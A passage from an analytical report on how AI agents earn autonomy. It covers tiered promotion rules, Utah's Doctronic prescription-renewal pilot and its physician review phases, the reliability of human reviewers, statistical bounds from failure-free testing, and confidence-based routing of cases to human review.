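| L2, autonomous | Acts alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in when exceptions arise |

Moving from observation to L0 requires only a person's authorisation. For later promotions, the system divides the agent's work on a skill into windows of N consecutive outputs. The correction rate of a window, written ρ, is the number of outputs that a person had to correct, divided by N. The agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

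1. The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the window's outputs reaches a minimum score.
4. A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records who did so.

Suppose each window contains 100 refund claims, the limit is 5 per cent, and the clerks correct 12, 9, 7 and then 4 claims. After the fourth window, the agent meets the first two conditions, because 4 per cent is below both 12 per cent and the limit. It still needs a signature and, if there is a scorer, a satisfactory score.

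The system moves a skill down a tier without needing a signature when the correction rate exceeds a second limit, or when incoming cases differ too much from those the agent has handled before. To recover the tier, the agent must meet the promotion conditions again and obtain a new authorisation. Requiring approval only for promotion makes sense for a company that pays invoices, because waiting for a manager to approve a demotion could cost more than an unnecessary demotion.

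An agent that needed no corrections in any window would fail the formula's first condition, because zero is not lower than zero. The rule therefore suits an agent that starts badly and learns from its corrections, which is how Weber and Taneja design theirs, better than one that is good from the start. But each correction changes a learning agent, so the older windows describe a slightly different agent from the current one. The rate also gives every correction the same weight, so a clerk who fixes a misspelt name adds as much to it as one who stops a 5,000-euro payment to a fraudster.

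The step from L1 to L2 is large. A person approves every output at L1 but steps in only for exceptions at L2, and there is no intermediate stage where someone checks every action afterwards. Corrections may then become rare simply because fewer people are looking, which weakens a demotion rule that counts them. Automatic scoring can fill part of the gap, but only if the scorer recognises the errors.

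Weber and Taneja have not tested promoting or demoting agents. In their pilot, one language model answered 40 to 60 prompts for each condition, and another scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as style and actionability. The average score was 0.717 when the first model could only look up passages in a collection of professional material. It rose to 0.957 after the researchers turned that material into structured guidance. When the prompts moved to a new subject, the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of combining answers brought it back to 0.957. These scores predate any human review and have no confidence intervals. They suggest that the software can detect and repair some changes in quality, as judged by another model. The pilot has no data on whether promoted agents make fewer serious mistakes.

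### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, has built an AI system that interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. Utah normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals, but the state can suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The agreement authorises the test but does not certify the product. The state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules for twelve months, and it expressly withholds any endorsement.

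The operating scope is narrow. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a dose. An attached list of roughly 190 drugs excludes controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label, and the system checks the prescription against dispensing records from Surescripts, a US prescription network. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also request a physician.

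Human review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system issues renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. The agreement requires physicians to review every case in the second phase, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a 10 per cent sample.

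In Phase One, the company must track how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical failure. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures, so state officials have to decide how often physicians should agree with the AI before it moves to Phase Two.

Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report. It gives the number of requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the rate of agreement for each group. It also includes the physicians' observations, information about complaints, and a random selection of successful and unsuccessful cases with identifying details removed. The company must separately report any patient harm it learns of. Separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials are useful because an AI could do well on one and badly on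 the other.

About three months after the launch, the state had received two monthly reports, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated each disagreement between the AI and a physician on a published scale of medical risk, and had rated none above "minor-to-moderate". The office did not yet have strong evidence that the service benefited patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of patient benefit for later phases.

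### 250 patients or 250 cases per drug class

News reports and the signed agreement differ on how the first 250 reviews are counted. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, which relays a Politico report, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Medical Economics (2026) likewise reported that Doctronic requires review of the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class. The count in the signed agreement is 250 patients across all drugs, and it appears in two separate passages. Doctronic may apply a stricter rule of its own, but the agreement does not require it to.

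The agreement's drug list uses at least nine groups, such as cardiovascular drugs and mental health drugs, so counting by group would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone on all of them. Counting by patient would require only 250, and most of those would involve common drugs. If one patient in 25 asks for a blood thinner, physicians will have checked only about ten such renewals. Good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence about blood thinners, just as success with refunds is weak evidence about account access.

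The Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical board in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that Phase One will not end at 250 patients unless the AI has shown consistent safety.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and escalated the other 28 per cent, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9 per cent. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. For 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 69 per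 cent of the escalations justified and 31 per cent too cautious.

The table converts these percentages to counts per 1,000 requests to make them easier to read. The pilot's actual sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare points out.

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
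| Renew | Neither agreed on the information available | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician found it too cautious | 87 |

By this count, the first physician agreed with the AI on about 85 per cent of requests. Most of the disagreement came from the AI being too cautious, which delays patients but leaves the decision with a physician. The 22 renewals that neither physician would approve as they stood are the greater concern. A physician can stop such renewals before they reach the pharmacy in Phase One, but in Phase Two the patient could have the tablets before a physician objects.

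The 97 per cent figure favours the AI because a second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If a second physician had read every recommended renewal and questioned 9 per cent of those the first had approved, only about 83 per cent would have had both physicians' approval. Disagreement between physicians is normal, and neither 83 nor 97 per cent would be the AI's true accuracy. But a company could choose whichever review rule gave the higher figure.

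The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This would be encouraging if pairs of physicians had independently read a representative sample of all cases. A second reading of only the disputed cases cannot show how often physicians agree with each other overall.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians found too cautious. The state office welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would move borderline cases from the escalated group into the approved group. The 91 per cent figure does not cover approvals of those cases, so the company would need a new count for the changed version. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar whose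 commentary TechTarget cites, gave a related warning that vendors may substantially change an accepted tool without facing the scrutiny it first received.

### Why 99.2 per cent and 91 per cent are not comparable

Before the pilot, Doctronic told Utah that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases. The figure impressed the state's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). This figure and the pilot's 91 per cent come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that the AI did worse with real patients.

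The 500 cases were urgent-care video or telephone consultations, in which a patient typically brings a new complaint. The researchers compared the AI's plan with that of the clinician who had already treated the patient. In the pilot, physicians judged whether a patient should continue a particular drug for a long-term condition. That decision may depend on the patient's kidney function or blood pressure over the past year, and those records matter less in treating a new complaint such as a sore throat.

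The standard of agreement was also looser in the earlier study. According to iatroX's *Doctronic's "Autonomous AI Doctor" Claims*, a company blog, the study counted plans as matching if they were "clinically compatible". The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 of 500 cases (81 per cent). The plans differed in only four cases, so the study counted plans as matching in at least 91 cases where the diagnoses differed. Different diagnoses can lead to compatible plans because rest, fluids and a follow-up appointment suit many illnesses. A physician in the pilot had to accept or question one specific renewal, which left less room for different answers to count as agreement.

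The denominators differ too. The 99.2 per cent covers all 500 consultations, while the 91 per cent covers only the renewals the AI recommended and leaves out the 28 per cent it escalated. Doctronic's two founders also co-wrote the study. As evidence for the pilot, the study resembles a shadow operation on a related task. It gave some reason to think the system could reason about patients, but it did not test the decision Utah was about to hand over.

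### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

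The state refused the next day. In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce stressed that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch, that a physician still reviewed every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It invited the board, whose role is advisory, to examine the agreement rates as they came in.

Physician review addresses the board's concern only during Phase One, because the plan is to reduce that review later. The same difficulty affects the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), which considered whether the AI should have to consult a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but a full record may also show that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a specialist stopped the drug last month. The office acknowledged that such information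 matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's focus. But a strict requirement would exclude many patients, because roughly a tenth to a quarter of American adults, depending on the survey, have no regular doctor.

The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they declined. It argued partly that many human prescribers also renew drugs without a full record, that the drug list already left out the most sensitive drugs, and that physicians checked every renewal in Phase One. Only the third reason will stop applying in Phase Two, when physicians will no longer check every renewal.

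The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and other drugs of that type from the list.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI should ask about bleeding, symptoms of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and regular visits.
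- The AI should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90.

The state's slides record one drug removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. Neither source names the drugs, though flecainide is the only one the memorandum named for removal. These changes came from clinicians reading the list, and the agreement rate could not have prompted them. A pilot with few patients on a rarely prescribed heart drug may never include a patient whom a routine renewal would harm.

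### Developments since July 2026

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase One. Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had begun an independent review of the results and formed a joint working group with the medical board. The agreement's twelve months ended in late October, although Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year. On 4 November, HealthDay reported that the state had kept the programme, but did not mention an extension or a move to Phase Two.

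*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three more health pilots that Utah announced on 5 October. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health will issue new prescriptions for acne. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

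Nolla's AI goes a step further than Doctronic's because it chooses a treatment that no clinician has prescribed before. The risk is lower in another respect, since it can prescribe only eight creams and gels. Its review stages follow the same pattern with smaller numbers:

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
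| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampled review | 5 to 10 per cent each month | At least 10 per cent each month |
| Reviewers | Company physicians at first; the state later began an independent review | A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews |

The last row shows the most important change. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and someone the company did not choose will oversee its AI's judgement.

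### Checking the reviewer

Evidence from supervised practice is only as reliable as the supervisors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 970 are right and 30 wrong. A clerk who approves all the right ones and catches every mistake records 97 per cent agreement. A clerk who catches only half the mistakes records 98.5 per cent, and one who clicks "approve" without reading records 100 per cent, so the least attentive clerk gives the agent its best result. Under the Digital Apprentice formula, a correction rate that falls because the clerk is losing interest looks the same as one that falls because the agent is improving, a weakness that Weber and Taneja acknowledge.

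Attentive reviewers can also be wrong. Utah's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't ask, the physician and the AI could agree on a harmful renewal. The physicians in the published results also worked for Doctronic, whose business depends on reaching the later phases. They questioned about one in eleven of the renewals the AI recommended, which suggests they weren't approving them automatically, but the results don't show what they missed in the rest.

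Research on human attention suggests that reviewers miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent improves. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Checking a prescription is a different task, so the effect may not be the same size. But a reviewer of a good agent is also looking for rare errors among many correct proposals.

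Trust in a machine adds to this effect. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews studies of people who monitor automated systems. It finds that they overlook failures mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A physician who clears a queue of renewals between appointments has similarly divided attention.

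Reviewers' tiredness is a separate problem. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Jeffrey Linder and colleagues, 2014) examined visits to primary care clinicians for coughs, colds and similar infections. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were about a quarter higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. The study was observational, so patients who come later may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. But the pattern is what one would expect if tired clinicians choose the answer that needs the least discussion, which for a reviewer of AI proposals is usually to approve.

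Ordinary care has the same weakness. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy observed that a covering clinician often approves refill requests from a queue with little individual review. This is a fair reason not to hold the AI to a standard that human prescribers do not meet. Physicians may also bring the habit of quick approval to their review of the AI.

One remedy is a blind second review, in which another physician receives the patient's file and decides from scratch, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first physician's answer. The organisation should draw these cases at random from all requests, including those on which the AI and the first physician agreed, because both could have made the same mistake. For some cases, the second physician should also obtain the full medical record or telephone the patient, since two people reading the same incomplete file tend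 to miss the same fact. This is slow and expensive, so it is practical only for a sample. Utah's second review was instead meant to settle disputes over renewals that the first physician had questioned.

Another remedy is to plant cases with known errors in the reviewer's queue, which Weber and Taneja recommend under the name "seeded checks". Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. If the refund company plants 40 false claims among the agent's proposals and the clerk catches 28, the clerk's detection rate is 70 per cent. Suppose the clerk also corrected 21 real errors in the same 1,000 proposals. At that detection rate, there were probably about 30 real errors (21 divided by 0.7), and the clerk missed about nine. The company can now estimate the agent's error rate at roughly 3 per cent, rather than the 2.1 per cent it would get by counting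 only the corrections.

The estimate holds only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Staff tend to plant mistakes they can think of, such as a refund for an item nobody bought, while the agent may make subtler ones. Past errors found through complaints or audits are better ones to plant. The payment system must also block any planted claim that the clerk approves, and in a clinic the software must stop a planted prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires neither planted cases nor blind review.

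## How many supervised cases are enough, and how much human review to keep

Planted errors and blind reviews show a company how well its reviewers judge the agent. The company still has to decide how many cases they should review before the agent acts alone, and which cases they should keep reviewing afterwards. Utah's pilot sets its first threshold at 250 patients, and a short calculation shows what a company can conclude from a sample of that size.

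### What a run of clean cases shows

Suppose the refund agent gets a fixed share p of claims wrong. Its chance of getting one claim right is 1 − p, and its chance of getting n independent claims right in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on 2 per cent of claims has a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 claims without an error, but less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 250 without one.

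To draw a conclusion from a clean run, the company finds the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n clean cases, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing that run. The matching success rate, 0.05^(1/n), is called the *lower confidence bound*. It is the lowest success rate compatible with the results at that confidence level. For 250 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

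*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that confidence of this kind describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass. It does not mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. If a company tests only bad agents, every agent that passes is bad, whatever the confidence level.

The same formula gives the number of clean cases needed for a chosen failure rate, n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up:

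| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 2 per cent | 149 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

By these numbers, refusing all 50 false claimants on the refund checklist is compatible with paying up to 5.8 per cent of false claimants, and 30 clean recoveries from a payment failure are compatible with a 9.5 per cent rate of double payments. Each kind of case needs its own count. If ten of Utah's first 250 patients take a blood thinner, ten correct renewals are compatible with a 26 per cent failure rate on that drug.

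A test that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. An agent that fails on one claim in 200 is twice as good as the 1 per cent requirement, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 claims without an error. A longer test can allow some failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, give the general formula, which adds up the chances of no failures, one failure and so on up to the permitted number. The total must not exceed 5 per cent for an agent exactly at the limit. For a limit of 1 per cent, it produces these tests:

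| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing for an agent that fails on 0.5 per cent | Chance of passing for an agent that fails on 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 1 | 473 | 32 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 2 | 628 | 39 per cent | 97 per cent |

An agent that fails on 1 per cent of claims is equally likely to pass any of the three tests. The longer tests take more of the clerks' time, but a good agent is more likely to pass them.

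### Four assumptions behind the numbers

The formula assumes that test cases are independent and resemble real work, that reviewers judge them correctly, and that the agent stays the same throughout.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will meet in use. They point out that reliability depends on where a program runs, so the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Suppose the refund agent misjudges one in five claims about goods damaged in transit and gets everything else right. If such claims make up 1 per cent of the test, the agent fails on 0.2 per cent of cases and has a 55 per cent chance of completing 299 without an error. If the company then changes its courier and damage claims rise to 10 per cent,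 the agent fails on 2 per cent of all claims. Drawing test cases at random from recent claims is better than letting staff choose them, but the sample can't reflect later changes such as a new courier.

Independence fails when cases share a cause. Three hundred claims may come from 30 faulty batches of lamps, and the agent will probably treat all the claims from one batch alike. In the extreme case, the company has only 30 separate observations, and a clean record supports a bound of 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, acknowledge that successive decisions by a self-driving car are at best approximately independent. To allow for dependence between runs, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model with two failure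 probabilities, one for any run of the program and one for a run that follows a failure.

Running the same case again does not add an independent case either. Suppose the agent mishandles every claim that involves two discount codes, and 3 per cent of claims do. A test of 30 claims has a 40 per cent chance of containing none of them, and running each of those claims ten times leaves that chance unchanged. With 300 different claims, the chance of missing the fault falls to about one in 9,000. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether the agent decides the same claim differently on different days, but the company should count each claim only once.

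Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the bound. If clerks catch 70 per cent of errors, as in the example with planted claims, 250 apparently clean cases support a bound of 1.7 per cent on the failure rate, not 1.2. The company would need 427 apparently clean cases to support a bound of 1 per cent. Some decisions are also hard to judge. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes a car brake. A safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A refused refund raises the same problem, since the company may never learn whether a customer who gave up had a valid claim.

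The log should also record what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor whose records only count failures, without separating false alarms from missed dangers, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. If an entry in a refund log contains only "corrected by clerk", the assessor can't tell whether the agent paid a false claim or refused a valid one.

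A company is most likely to deliberately break the assumption that the agent stays the same. If a clerk finds an error at case 180, the developer will want to correct the agent's instructions and continue from case 181. But the correction may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. Under the strict rule, the count restarts at zero after the repair.

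Repeated repair also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analyse test data from a command and control system that became more reliable during testing. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so those that remain cause failures less often and take longer to find.

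### Why the test needs a fixed end

The formula also assumes that the company chose the number of cases in advance. An agent that fails on 1 per cent of claims will eventually handle 299 in a row without a failure. On average this takes about 1,900 claims, or five days at 400 refunds a day. A manager who ends the trial when such a run appears will therefore pass the agent, although a single test of 299 cases would have failed it 95 times in 100.

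A milder version, which looks like diligence, is to extend the test after a failure. The company plans a test of 299 cases with no failures allowed. If one occurs, the company extends the test to 473 cases with one failure allowed, and then, if needed, to 628 with two. Each test alone gives an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit a 5 per cent chance of passing. With all three available, the agent's chance rises to about 9 per cent, because each extension gives it another chance to pass by luck.

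A company can avoid this problem by writing down the number of cases and the permitted failures before the trial starts. If it wants to look at the results along the way, it can use a sequential test, which applies a stricter standard at each look so that the overall chance of a false pass stays at 5 per cent. It should also write down what would end the trial early, so that an agent doesn't keep paying forged invoices just to complete the sample. An agent stopped for causing harm fails the trial, so stopping early for that reason doesn't create false confidence.

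Testing many agents creates the same bias. If a company tries 16 agents that are all exactly at the limit, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 56 per cent. The company would then put an agent that passed into service.

### Failures too rare to count

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to deaths on American roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths no more often than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles could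 be enough to test those rates.

Littlewood and Strigini had found a similar limit for software in general. Under their model, if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is one half. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. The requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such high reliability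 is hard to demonstrate this way.

If a company can tolerate paying one forged invoice in every 100,000, its agent must process about 300,000 invoices without paying a forged one to show that it meets that standard. At 40 invoices a day, that takes about 20 years.

Testing the dangerous situation directly takes fewer cases. Littlewood and Strigini mention the probability of failure on demand, a measure for equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a nuclear reactor's shutdown system. For the agent, the demand is a forged invoice. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is forged, and the agent stops all 299 forgeries in a test. We can then be 95 per cent confident that it pays at most 1 per cent of forgeries, or one forged invoice in every 200,000 invoices. A test using the normal mix of invoices would need about 600,000 to show the same thing.

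Testing the agent with forgeries works only if they are as good as real ones and the company knows how often real ones arrive. The quality and frequency of real forgeries may change once fraudsters learn that a program handles the payments. The test also covers only dangers that someone has thought of. For losses the company could not survive, a payment limit that the agent cannot change is better protection than any number of supervised cases handled without error.

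### What earlier evidence can add

A company may have reasons to trust an agent before the trial begins, such as good results in simulation or the record of similar agents from the same developer. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. The usual method requires a full *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few people hold beliefs that detailed, so they have to invent some of the details, and these can change the result when the test produces few or no failures.

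Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao and colleagues start from one statement, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the agent fails on at most 0.1 per cent of cases". Many distributions fit the statement, and the method picks the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. When the test produces no failures, the result is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

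Here ε is the developer's target for the failure rate, θ is the confidence before the test that the agent meets that target, and p is the looser limit the company wants to establish. The formula assumes that a good agent only just meets the target and that a bad one is only just worse than p, which makes the bad agent as hard as possible to detect.

For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues set the target at a hundredth of the human death rate and asked how many miles without a death would show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With 90 per cent prior confidence in the target, the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 10 per cent prior confidence, it is 476 million. The same formula applied to refunds, with a target of 0.1 per cent and a limit of 1 per cent, gives:

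| Confidence in the target before the test | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 83 |
| 50 per cent | 326 |
| 10 per cent | 569 |

The method requires more than the standard 299 cases unless prior confidence is at least about 56 per cent. At 90 per cent it requires 216 fewer, so the company must be able to justify that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini offer a rule for judging a development method by its record. If the method has succeeded in all n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight attempts would therefore justify 90 per cent. But each success means an earlier agent whose true failure rate was no more than 0.1 per cent, and showing that takes 2,995 cases without a failure for each agent. The new agent must also be similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of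 no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

For this reason, they were pessimistic about using prior belief to demonstrate extreme reliability. In one example, an observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. The observer must be almost that confident before the test, so the test adds very little. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful because they set more modest requirements and because part of a system may be simple enough to verify. In a car, that part might be a separate unit that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. In a refund system, it is the block on large payments.

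The conservative method also requires much more evidence than the classical method when there are failures. In an example with 43 deaths, supporting the same claim took 79 billion miles under the conservative method and 5 billion under the classical one. A clean record greatly helps a developer who says the system is nearly perfect, but a failure counts heavily against that claim.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much testing a new version needs. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. A developer who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further testing. One who is 99 per cent certain needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80 per cent certain needs 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the developer had strong grounds for trusting the old design but is only 80 per cent certain that the new one is no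 worse. A vendor's assurance that an update is "probably fine" may therefore not reduce the testing needed.

### Choosing which cases people should review

A company can also let the agent settle the easy claims and send the rest to a clerk, rather than requiring it to pass or fail on its own. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from Scale AI, proposes a procedure for certifying this arrangement by testing the agent and its reviewers as one system. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

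The agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the result, and otherwise a person reviews it. The reliability of the whole is:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·h

In this formula, c is the share of cases the system accepts without review, a is the success rate among those cases, and h is the success rate among the cases people review. Suppose the refund agent is right on 800 of 1,000 claims. It is confident about 700 of them, and 630 of those are right. Clerks decide 285 of the other 300 correctly. The joint reliability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 91.5 per cent. If the company had picked the 300 claims for review at random, the joint reliability would have been 84.5 per cent, with the same agent, clerks and amount of work. The benefit comes from the agent being less confident when it is wrong.

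The company wants the threshold that meets its target with the least review. The danger is that it finds one that suits the test cases by luck. Chatrath and colleagues guard against this in four steps:

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the threshold with the least human review whose estimated reliability exceeds the target by a safety margin.
3. Freeze the threshold.
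4. On the second half, calculate the lower confidence bound for R. The arrangement qualifies only if this bound reaches the target.

If it fails, the company may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases. If the company changes anything after looking at the second half, it needs new cases.

### Sixteen agents and 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on audits of hospital records. An agent might have to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". Sixteen agents each processed 750 cases, 375 in each half. The target was 76 per cent and the safety margin five percentage points, so a threshold had to reach 81 per cent on the first half. No people reviewed the cases; the researchers assumed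 that reviewers would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

The table shows eight of the sixteen. The accuracy figures come from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half. All figures are percentages.

| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Joint reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies at 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 | 21.3 | 84.3 | 81.1 | Yes |
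| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 22.4 | 83.9 | 80.7 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7 | 10.9 | 76.2 | 72.5 | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 82.8 | 79.7 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 29.6 | 85.6 | 82.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 100 | 90.0 | 90.0 | Only with full review |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4 | 33.9 | 80.9 | 77.7 | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4 | 61.9 | 87.4 | 85.1 | Yes |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but out of 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would send 392 to a clinician and Sonnet 5 would send 296. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were compared at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Across all sixteen agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence distinguished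 right answers from wrong ones.

With Sonnet 5, the system accepted 264 of 375 audits (70.4 per cent). About 84 per cent of those were right, with a lower confidence bound of about 79.5 per cent. Reviewers handle the remaining 29.6 per cent of cases, with an assumed success rate of 90 per cent. The lower bound for all cases combined is therefore 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 82.6 per cent.

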